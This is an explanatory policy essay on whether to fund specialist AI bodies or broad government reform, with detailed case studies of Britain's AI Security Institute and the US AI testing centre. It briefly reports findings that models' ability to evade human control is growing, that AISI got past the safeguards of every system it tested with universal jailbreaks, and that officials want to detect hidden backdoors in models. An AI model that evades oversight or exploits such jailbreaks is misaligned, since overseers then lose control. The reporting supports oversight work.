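# Specialist AI bodies or broad administrative reform: how to spend money on government's ability to handle AI

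## The two ways of spending, and how to compare them

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. Advanced artificial intelligence makes unusual demands on it, because somebody in government has to understand what a new AI model can do, and somebody else has to write the rule, sign the contract or run the emergency response that follows. A treasury or private donor that wants to help government prepare can spend money in two ways. With $50 million, for example, it could fund a single unit of AI researchers and engineers, or it could fund faster hiring, better purchasing and better management across departments, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

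Some donors face this choice now. In 2026, Caleb Watney announced a new team at the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. The team aims to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. Watney's remit covers both kinds of spending and doesn't specify how much should go to each.

A *specialist body* is a government unit set up to deal with one technology and staffed mainly by people who know it. The European AI Office, for example, has legal powers to supervise the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. A *technical advisory office* is a specialist body that informs decision-makers but has no legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one example. It studies the risks of frontier models, the most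 capable general-purpose models of the day, so that governments can act on its findings.

*General competence* is how well a government as a whole hires, buys, manages, decides and carries out its decisions, whatever the subject. One measure is how long it takes to fill a post. In the United States, filling one "typically takes months", according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). *Broad administrative reform* is spending, or a change of rules, meant to raise general competence across many departments. Canada tried this in 2011, when it created Shared Services Canada to bring the federal government's IT services into one organisation.

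The two categories overlap in some cases. For example, a rule that lets every department hire engineers quickly is a broad reform, but an AI unit may well be the first to benefit from it.

### The case for a dedicated body

The British government set up its institute because, according to its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, acting in such a new and fast-moving field requires governments to develop their own technical expertise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the alternative, in which a handful of companies hold the expertise in advanced AI while government tries to catch up (CNAS 2025). An official who has to ask a company whether its model is dangerous, and cannot judge the answer, can do little to supervise that company.

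The fullest argument comes from *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. It has four premises. First, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which policies will suit them. Third, a technology so important militarily will end up under some government oversight, whatever one's politics. Fourth, the institutions needed to govern it take years to build. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should hold off on heavy regulation for now but start building now the ability to regulate well later.

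The fourth premise matters most when comparing budgets. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting legal powers that can adapt as the technology changes all take a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. An agency that begins collecting safety reports from AI companies today also gets practice in storing, reading and passing on sensitive material, so it doesn't have to learn how during an emergency.

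A California bill shows how permanent expert staff might be useful. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to correct the threshold. An agency with authority over the definition and staff who followed training costs could have corrected it much faster.

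Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because the stakes justify accepting even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. This argument supports a large budget but does not show where to spend it, since a five per cent chance of helping would also justify procurement reform. Money may matter little beside the stakes, but ministers' attention and capable recruits are scarce, and the two ways of spending compete for both.

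The most serious objection to the dedicated body is that it may end up advising a state that cannot act. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe a tax department that adopted an AI system for detecting fraudulent firms. The system identified such firms correctly, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently, because nobody had set out a process for tracking flags or acting on them. An AI institute's warning about a dangerous model can likewise be correct and confirmed without the government acting on it.

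Winter and Bullock partly concede this. They call recruitment the most important factor in building capacity, a priority Charlie Bullock (2026) repeats in a shorter piece. They also say that more money for AI bodies is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that these bodies need new powers to hire and contract. Their remedies include a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call up in an emergency, and, in the EU, faster hiring and less pressure to balance the nationalities of staff. These remedies address problems of personnel administration that predate AI offices.

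### The case for general competence

Discussions of national strength in AI usually list computing power, energy, talent and capital. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, Keegan McBride (2025), an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, adds bureaucracy, which McBride thinks is neglected. Much of what states will have to do because of AI is large-scale administrative work, such as doubling a country's electricity generation or managing an economy that technology has disrupted. McBride also shows that a country can be strong in AI technology or in administration without being strong in both. The United States has the leading AI companies but no clear idea of what an AI-enabled bureaucracy should look like. India and the EU have no comparable companies, but they have built digital identity systems and public services that other countries copy. However, McBride's subject is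 rivalry between states and the evidence concerns service delivery, so it remains unclear whether a government with excellent digital identity would cope better with a dangerous model.

Mark Robbins, a Canadian public servant, argued more directly against a specialist body in the magazine Policy Options, about nine years after the founding of Shared Services Canada. Robbins compared AI to electricity, which is used in every field, and nobody would want one department to regulate every use of electricity. The rules for an AI traffic camera have more to do with the existing rules for traffic cameras than with an AI that plays chess. Robbins also argued that a central department would take away the few experts other departments had. Creating it would involve years of fighting over powers and staff, during which the government would do very little to govern AI.

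The first of these points is weaker now than when Robbins wrote. "AI" then meant a collection of separate tools, but a single frontier model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions, so many departments can learn something they need to know from one careful test of it. Robbins was also arguing against a ministry that would hold all of a government's AI capacity. AISI is nothing like that, and Robbins accepted that a small research body with one mandate could make technical sense. The point about draining departments of experts holds up better, because it depends on how scarce experts are, not on the state of the technology.

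Robbins cited Shared Services Canada as a warning against centralising AI. It was blamed for worse government IT, and by 2020 the government that inherited it thought it needed "renewal". But the scheme was also a broad administrative reform, meant to make every department work better, so it counts at least as much against the belief that such reforms deliver what they promise.

General competence appeals to donors because it might serve many purposes at once. Watney defines a capable institution as one with the legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and practical ability to accomplish its goals, and argues that these building blocks are the same across policy areas. A government that can deal quickly with security flaws exposed by AI is also more likely to speed up clinical trials for AI-designed drugs. In its broadest form, the argument applies to every cause a donor might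 have. Food aid does not arrive where the state cannot maintain roads, and a good pandemic plan fails if the agency responsible carries it out badly. Ann Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, reaches a similar diagnosis from inside public administration. She argues that agencies' own habits, above all excessive caution and rigid hierarchy, limit what they gain from AI more than any lack of interest in the tools does.

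Improving one government function may not improve the rest, even though good institutions do well at many things. Wealth and public trust may explain why some governments are good at all of them, and a grant cannot buy either. Reform also has opponents, because many of the veto points and procedures that slow a government down protect somebody's income or property. Watney emphasises shared building blocks but also wants a properly funded American AI testing centre, at about $84 million a year.

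The corresponding objection to general competence is that a well-run state may still not understand AI. A ministry can run a faultless tender for an AI system even if none of its staff could describe how the system might fail. Winter and Bullock point to the International Energy Agency, which for more than a decade predicted that the growth of solar power would level off while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 per cent a year. They give this as an example of how badly institutions handle exponential change, and AI may be changing exponentially too. But the agency is full of energy specialists and still got its forecasts wrong, so the example should also slightly lower confidence in specialist bodies.

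### Buying some of both

Several writers favour spending on both. In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob observes that the US federal government takes up AI more slowly than private companies do. The Department of Defense alone accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob fears that a widening gap will leave officials unable to check companies' claims or respond to AI-driven problems as fast as they arise, and doubts that normal levels of competence will be enough. The paper recommends technical staff and proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the American testing centre, as well as simpler procurement, faster hiring and modern IT across government.

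Vaintrob's timing argument resembles Winter and Bullock's. After buying a new system, an agency must still train its staff, vet new recruits and rebuild the older systems around it, so the work has to begin before a crisis. Unlike them, Vaintrob also stresses that a government that adopts AI too slowly now may adopt it in a panic later, with less testing and less bargaining power over its suppliers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up, although a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it.

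Vaintrob also plans for the government failing. If the federal government becomes largely ineffective, private auditors, other countries or AI companies would have to take over some of its functions. If it rushes, teams of experts on standby could limit the damage. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* combines the two kinds of spending differently, with policy processes that can change course faster and deeper technical expertise in all government institutions.

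Vaintrob's recommendations are hard to disagree with, but they are weak as advice about money because Vaintrob doesn't price them or rank them by value. A funder who accepts them all still has to decide whether the next million goes to the AI unit or to the personnel office, and would need to know what each has achieved in practice.

Two doubts apply to both ways of spending. A government may be able to regulate AI but not want to, in which case the problem is not a lack of expertise or good management. A more capable state can also do harm more effectively. For that reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations and favour abilities, such as testing models for safety, that protect citizens without giving officials much new power over them. It is harder to be selective with general competence, because a state that gets better at everything also gets better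 at surveillance.

### Four tests

Most of the disagreement is about factual assumptions in the arguments. Four questions make these assumptions explicit, and the answer to each could favour either side.

*Transfer* is the degree to which competence built for ordinary or earlier tasks helps in a new technical crisis. The best-known theory of it comes from research on companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new external information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, which the paper calls absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. The paper draws on evidence from psychology, including a finding that students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. If learning works by connecting new information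 to existing knowledge, it is hardest in a field where the learner has none.

The best theoretical support for a specialist body is lockout, Cohen and Levinthal's term for an extreme consequence of ceasing to invest in a fast-moving field. A firm that stops investing loses the ability to notice which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. By the time the reason is plain, catching up costs more. A government with no AI expertise might be in the same trap, unable to tell that it needs any.

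Other parts of the theory point the opposite way. Many organisations rely on a few gatekeepers who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that this may not be enough, because the colleagues need some background of their own to use what they hear, and because in a period of rapid change nobody can be sure where in the organisation new information should go. They also cite Lee and Allen's 1982 finding that firms take a considerable time to integrate new technical staff. They connect the delay with how much of an organisation's working knowledge is unwritten, so that newcomers learn it only by working there. A researcher hired from an AI company, for example, knows the models but not how a minister reaches a decision. All this concerns firms that compete for profit, so it offers hypotheses about governments more than findings. It also leaves open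 what counts as *related* knowledge, such as how much buying vaccines in a hurry has in common with containing a rogue AI system.

*Absorptive capacity* has a second meaning, from the study of foreign aid, which is the one we need to compare budgets. *Aid Absorption* (Haider, 2018) quotes the economists Bourguignon and Sundberg, who define it as the ability to use additional aid "without pronounced inefficiency of public spending" and without harmful side effects. Many studies have found that past some point each further dollar of aid achieves less, according to *Measuring absorptive capacity constraints to foreign aid* (Feeny and de Silva, 2012). For any organisation, absorptive capacity in this sense is how much money it can use well in a given period before extra money achieves little. An institute could be excellent at learning, which is Cohen and Levinthal's sense of the term, and still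 be unable to hire fifty good people this year.

A small AI unit may soon reach the limit of how much money it can use, because few people have the skills and private employers can pay them many times a government salary. The wider civil service can absorb almost any sum, but it can do so without visible effect. Watney expects a shortage of people to hold back work on AI policy more than a shortage of funding. If that is right, extra money for either purpose will achieve little until the rules on pay and recruitment change.

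*Durability* is whether a capacity keeps its staff, budget and independence when governments and policies change. A specialist body has a name, a director and a line in the budget, so a new administration can quickly close or redirect it. Watney worries about institutions that one administration builds and the next guts. This visibility can also protect a body if it has a founding statute and people outside government who would miss it, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the American centre a basis in law. No single decision can undo an improvement spread over forty departments, but nobody has the job of defending it, and it can decay without anyone voting to end it. General reforms also usually take years to show results, so an election may come before the benefits do.

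*Reach* is the share of the government functions needed in a crisis that a spending option improves. CNAS names three capacities that governments need to handle AI: awareness of the situation, agility in policy, and response to incidents. A team of model testers contributes mainly to awareness. Policy and incident response also depend on legislatures, regulators, police forces and hospitals, which the testers do not control but a broad reform might improve. However, a broad reform adds reach only where it improves functions needed in an AI emergency, so a better-run pensions office would add none. Specialist work can also have wide reach, since one warning that a new model is good at breaking into software is useful to every department that runs software, provided each has someone who can act on it.

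### Why these cases

No government has given equal sums to an AI unit and to general reform and then compared the results, so the evidence has to come mainly from cases: the British and American AI institutes, two AI security incidents of 2026, the COVID-19 pandemic, and older bodies that dealt with steamboats, embryo research and nuclear power or advised Congress. There are also studies of management in government, some of which measure effects across many offices at once.

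The cases were chosen because each bears on at least one of the tests and is well documented. This favours bodies that succeeded or failed memorably over those that did modest work for a few years and then merged into something else. The proportion of successes among the cases therefore doesn't show how often specialist bodies succeed in general. It is also hard to tell how much credit a successful body deserves, because governments that set up good technical bodies tend to be competent, and the body may owe its success to the state around it. A single case can still disprove a general claim, such as that small expert units never outlive their founders, and it can show in detail how a warning reached the people who could act on it, or where it stopped.

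## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for it in April 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a meeting that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 a Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" to stress crime and national security.

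The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Its size, money and political support make it a favourable case for specialist bodies, so if it had achieved little, smaller ones would be hard to defend.

### A way round civil service rules

The founders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted something "like a startup in the government", and they started with pay. AISI's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists the full pay scale. Technical staff receive a base salary plus a technical allowance, which they can spend as they like.

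| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Allowance as share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | 63–88% |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | 79–101% |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | 94% |

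If the base salary is roughly what the civil service would normally pay someone of that seniority, AISI's technical staff earn between 60 and 100 per cent more than they would in an ordinary post. The comparison is rough because the government also has a pay framework for digital and data specialists, which does not cover this job. The government pays pension contributions only on the base salary. At level 7, those contributions are about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the full salary.

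The allowance let AISI compete for researchers, but it left ordinary pay scales unchanged, so it did not help tax offices or hospital trusts that need engineers. A broad pay reform would have helped them too, but it would have cost far more and probably taken years to negotiate.

AISI also has more freedom in whom it hires. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, according to its careers page of November 2026. Interviewers do not insist on the rigid answer formats common in civil service recruitment. Hiring is not obviously quick, though. Candidates for the programme manager's job had to get through a written application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three further interviews. They then needed security clearance, for which they should normally have lived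 in Britain for the past five years. This residence requirement removes much of the benefit of the looser nationality rule for that post.

The third departure is AISI's access to the prime minister and to public computing power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and formerly head of governance at OpenAI, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a worrying test result can reach Downing Street without going through a ministry. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor rather than a career official. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers in programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not have to buy all its computing power from its own budget.

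Leung told The Star in May 2026 that she lost sleep over how much faster AI was moving than the governments that have to respond to it. AISI's privileges deal with that problem for only one unit of government.

### How much money, and for how long

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. A hundred people on the top salary would cost about £17 million with pensions, a quarter of its budget. The rest has to cover computing, grants, and the policy and operations teams, but AISI could probably afford many more researchers if it could find them.

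Most of this money comes from the 2025 Spending Review, in which Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the legal news service Out-Law News. Highways Magazine reported that the review's wider AI funding ran for four financial years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share follows the same timetable, it comes to £60 million a year, close to the figure AISI gives.

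On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added to this funding, promising "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury gave no period for the sum, although it described another item in the same package, research on how AI will change jobs, as £10 million per year. Adding the new money to the £240 million gives £360 million, which is best read as a total for several years. Reading it as an annual budget would overstate AISI's size about fivefold.

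How fast AISI would have to grow depends heavily on how quickly the £120 million is to be spent, which is not stated. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget by £40 million, to a little over £100 million. Spent over two years, it would nearly double the annual budget. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives a larger figure of £500 million, but this covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier models.

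Whether AISI can use the extra money well is uncertain. In November, after the announcement, its careers page listed no open technical jobs, perhaps only because the money had not arrived or a recruitment round had just closed. But the same Treasury package pays for a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory and a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for security flaws across the economy. Both will presumably need the same kinds of people as AISI, so the three may bid against each other for staff with government money.

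### What the money has produced

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, some before their public release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That month it published the first public analysis of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models had improved quickly at offensive and defensive cyber tasks, and far surpassed PhD-level experts in some parts of chemistry and biology. Their ability to evade human control was also growing.

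The report also covered AISI's search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safety rules whatever the request. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. Finding a universal jailbreak took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

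AISI works with the companies on these safeguards, so it may have contributed to the improvement. However, the companies also had their own reasons to fix jailbreaks, which embarrass them in public, and the 40-fold figure doesn't show how much AISI contributed. Several hours may also be only a modest obstacle to a determined attacker.

Other products are useful to people outside government. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, saves other researchers from writing their own. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its tests, along with a benchmark of whether AI systems say they are AI when a user asks. The benchmark covers five languages, in text and speech. AISI has given or committed more than £15 million in research grants and has working agreements with Germany and Australia. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies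 train and test their models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

This is a respectable output for a three-year-old unit, and all of it adds to what people know about AI. But it doesn't by itself show that any minister or company acted differently.

### Did any decision change?

AISI's work may have prompted a letter that ministers sent to business leaders in April 2026. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said that new AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. The trade body techUK mentioned AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alongside the letter in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The timing is consistent with AISI's influence, but the new models' abilities were already public and the head of the National Cyber Security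 Centre published a similar warning at the same time, so the ministers might well have written their letter without AISI.

The evidence is better for a second case. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they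 also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by one of the MPs present, includes the transcript. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. He also gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Asked where this came from, he named AISI, along with his conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

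Within a day of AISI's warning letter, Burnham quoted it in Parliament and announced new government machinery to deal with the problem. Few technical units get such a quick response, but it is harder to tell how much the letter itself contributed. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. The day before the letter's date, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and people in the industry had been telling him that governments needed to step in. Governments also don't usually design a cabinet committee overnight. Most likely, AISI's advice over some months helped to persuade the prime minister, and the letter gave him the evidence and wording for a decision he had largely made.

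The change was also limited to a committee, a diplomatic programme and a request that the companies be transparent, none of which required developers to do anything new.

### Access without legal powers

As of early December 2026, no British statute required an AI developer to hand over a model before release, answer AISI's questions or act on its findings. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, would tighten the rules for IT providers and for organisations that run data centres or health, energy and water services, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not give AISI a right to test models.

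The weakness became public in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A month later The House, a magazine about Parliament, asked in a headline whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. At the November hearing, Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

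There are reasonable arguments that AISI can work without legal powers. Companies may show more to a body that cannot fine them, and AISI says its close relations with them have given it "privileged access to their development approaches". A regulator with a warrant might receive only the documents the law required. AISI can also test a model once it is on sale, so a company that refuses earlier access delays what the government learns about the model but cannot prevent all of it. A prime minister who can telephone the heads of the companies also has some influence over them without any statute.

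These replies are less convincing when the stakes are high. A company has least reason to share a model when the results might delay a profitable release, but if the model is good at breaking into computers, a government most needs to know in the weeks before release. Influence through phone calls lasts only as long as the prime minister stays interested and the companies want British approval. One of Burnham's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies. That would answer most of the criticism if it became law, but on 30 November it was an opening position for a negotiation, and Burnham was meanwhile offering AISI's evaluations to the companies as a service.

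AISI also relies on organisations it doesn't run to use its findings, and legal powers would not change that. In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was continuing. AISI had been reporting publicly for almost a year that models were getting better at cyber offence, but publishing those findings does not fix a department's systems, and defending departments was never AISI's job.

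Burnham therefore responded to the attack with general administrative measures. He asked DWP for an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government, and asked the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to amend the cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Although Britain had the largest AI testing team in the world, it had not yet decided whether its own departments should meet the security standards it was about to impose on water companies.

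Parliament has had trouble reaching AISI too. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that the meeting it requested in July had not been confirmed after almost two months. Britain was changing prime ministers at the time, which may explain some of the delay. But a small team with direct access to Downing Street will tend to serve Downing Street first and keep others who need its knowledge waiting.

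### Three prime ministers

AISI has outlasted the government that founded it. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in 2024 and kept AISI under Keir Starmer, whom Burnham succeeded in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). At the November hearing, Burnham made a point of crediting Sunak, an opponent, with creating "a global asset". The departments around AISI also changed. By September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended Cabinet and belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a department covering business, innovation, science and trade, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AISI's budget grew throughout these changes.

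AISI's senior staff have been less stable. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By November it had two new directors and listed Irving as a former chief scientist. A unit that hires from AI companies has to expect turnover, but much of AISI's value lies in what a few of its staff know. AISI also has no founding statute to protect it. No prime minister has yet wanted to close it, so its survival so far is little evidence of how it would fare under one who did.

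### AISI on the four tests

AISI's competence has carried over from one generation of AI to the next. Sunak set up the team in the year of the first popular chatbots, and three years later it could test models capable of multi-step cyberattacks. It is unknown whether AISI would help to run an emergency. On absorptive capacity, it has used about £66 million a year well, but nobody has shown that it can use 50% more. Its durability is good for a body without a statute, though all three prime ministers it has served under supported it. Its weakest point is reach. AISI informs the prime minister very well, but the DWP attack suggests that much of the government's exposure lies in places where better information from AISI would not be enough.

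## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the same year Britain founded AISI, with much the same job. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the branch of the Commerce Department that keeps the country's standards of measurement. The leading AI companies agreed with President Biden's administration to share details of their models with the institute, but this was voluntary, as in Britain.

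Since then, AISI's budget has grown under three prime ministers, and the institute still publishes its work. The US centre has changed its name twice and has a small fraction of AISI's funding. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings. Neither body was set up by statute, so comparing them helps to show what makes an expert unit last.

### New names and new tasks

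In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also shifted its focus towards national security risks and AI developed abroad, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has costed the centre's work. The new administration could have closed the institute, which its predecessor had set up, but kept it.

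A month later the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan called on the centre to bring AI experts into government, build tests for dangerous abilities, keep track of American and foreign models, and share what it learned with industry and international standards bodies. Officials would want the centre to tell them, for example, whether a model makes it easier to develop a biological weapon, or whether a Chinese model contains a hidden backdoor. However, the plan's recommendations to agencies were not binding, and only Congress could provide the money.

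In autumn 2026, after Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", the centre was renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its parent agency, NIST, had also retitled its general web page on AI by 30 September 2026. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still carries its original publication date. Unlike the centre's first renaming, the second seems to have brought no new mission.

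### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the centre's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million. The lower figure comes from the spending law signed on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Congress's instructions for that law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, require NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million. People often drop the "up to". For instance, a letter to Congress from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations describes the $10 million as simply allocated.

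IFP's $15 million figure includes about $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances IT improvements across government. This is half of a $10 million loan covering 2025 and 2026. The loan predates the Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, mainly to develop ways of testing AI systems so that federal agencies could adopt them safely. IFP counts it because the work overlaps. The centre therefore had about $15 million to spend in 2026, but a third of that was temporary.

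The choice of figure also affects comparisons with Britain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses the $10 million and puts the centre's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. Including the loan brings the share closer to a fifth.

Trump asked Congress for a large increase in the centre's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing in July, puts the centre's total under this request at $27 million. NIST officials put it at $28 million, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

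The $1 million gap is probably an accounting difference. The request would raise NIST's AI spending by $17 million, of which $16.053 million is to expand the centre and $0.947 million is for "adjustments" to existing spending. Adding only the expansion to the $11 million base gives $27 million, and adding the whole $17 million gives $28 million. It is less clear why the base is $11 million when Congress had allowed the centre no more than $10 million.

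The money for expansion would help to pay for 34 new posts. About $11 million of it would go on evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations of frontier models. (This $11 million is part of the increase and has nothing to do with the base of the same size.)

The same request would in effect build up the centre while shrinking the agency that houses it. Funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a cut nearly seven times the increase for AI. Quantum science would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The cuts could also hurt the centre, since people who test whether a model helps with biological weapons may want colleagues who understand biology.

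Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). This version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than Trump had asked for, according to Gates and Szakal's summary. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own draft on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre.

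Meanwhile, a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so almost two months into the fiscal year, the increase to $27 million was still only a request.

### The bill to put the centre into law

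Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, a step Winter and Bullock also recommend. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation permits funding but does not provide it, so the centre would still need Congress to appropriate money each year.

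The authorised sum is also less than the $27 million that the president requested. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want an argument about money to endanger the bill. Obernolte proposed and withdrew another amendment, which would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

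After the June vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a draft law that would combine the centre's statute with safety rules for frontier models and a ban on many state AI laws. Joining a larger package might help the centre get through Congress. But the ban is far more contentious than the centre, which every member of the committee voted for, and a fight over it could defeat both.

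### What would a fully staffed centre cost?

The right sum depends on how much of the Action Plan the centre is supposed to carry out, so Obernolte's uncertainty is understandable. IFP tried to work out the sum in 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos caught much of the federal government unprepared. It grouped the centre's tasks into four workstreams, estimated the staff each would need, and added the other costs of running an office.

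IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover the other internal costs of employing someone. The result is about $350,000 a year per technical employee. Dividing each workstream's cost by this figure gives the number of posts IFP must have assumed.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied posts |
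|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

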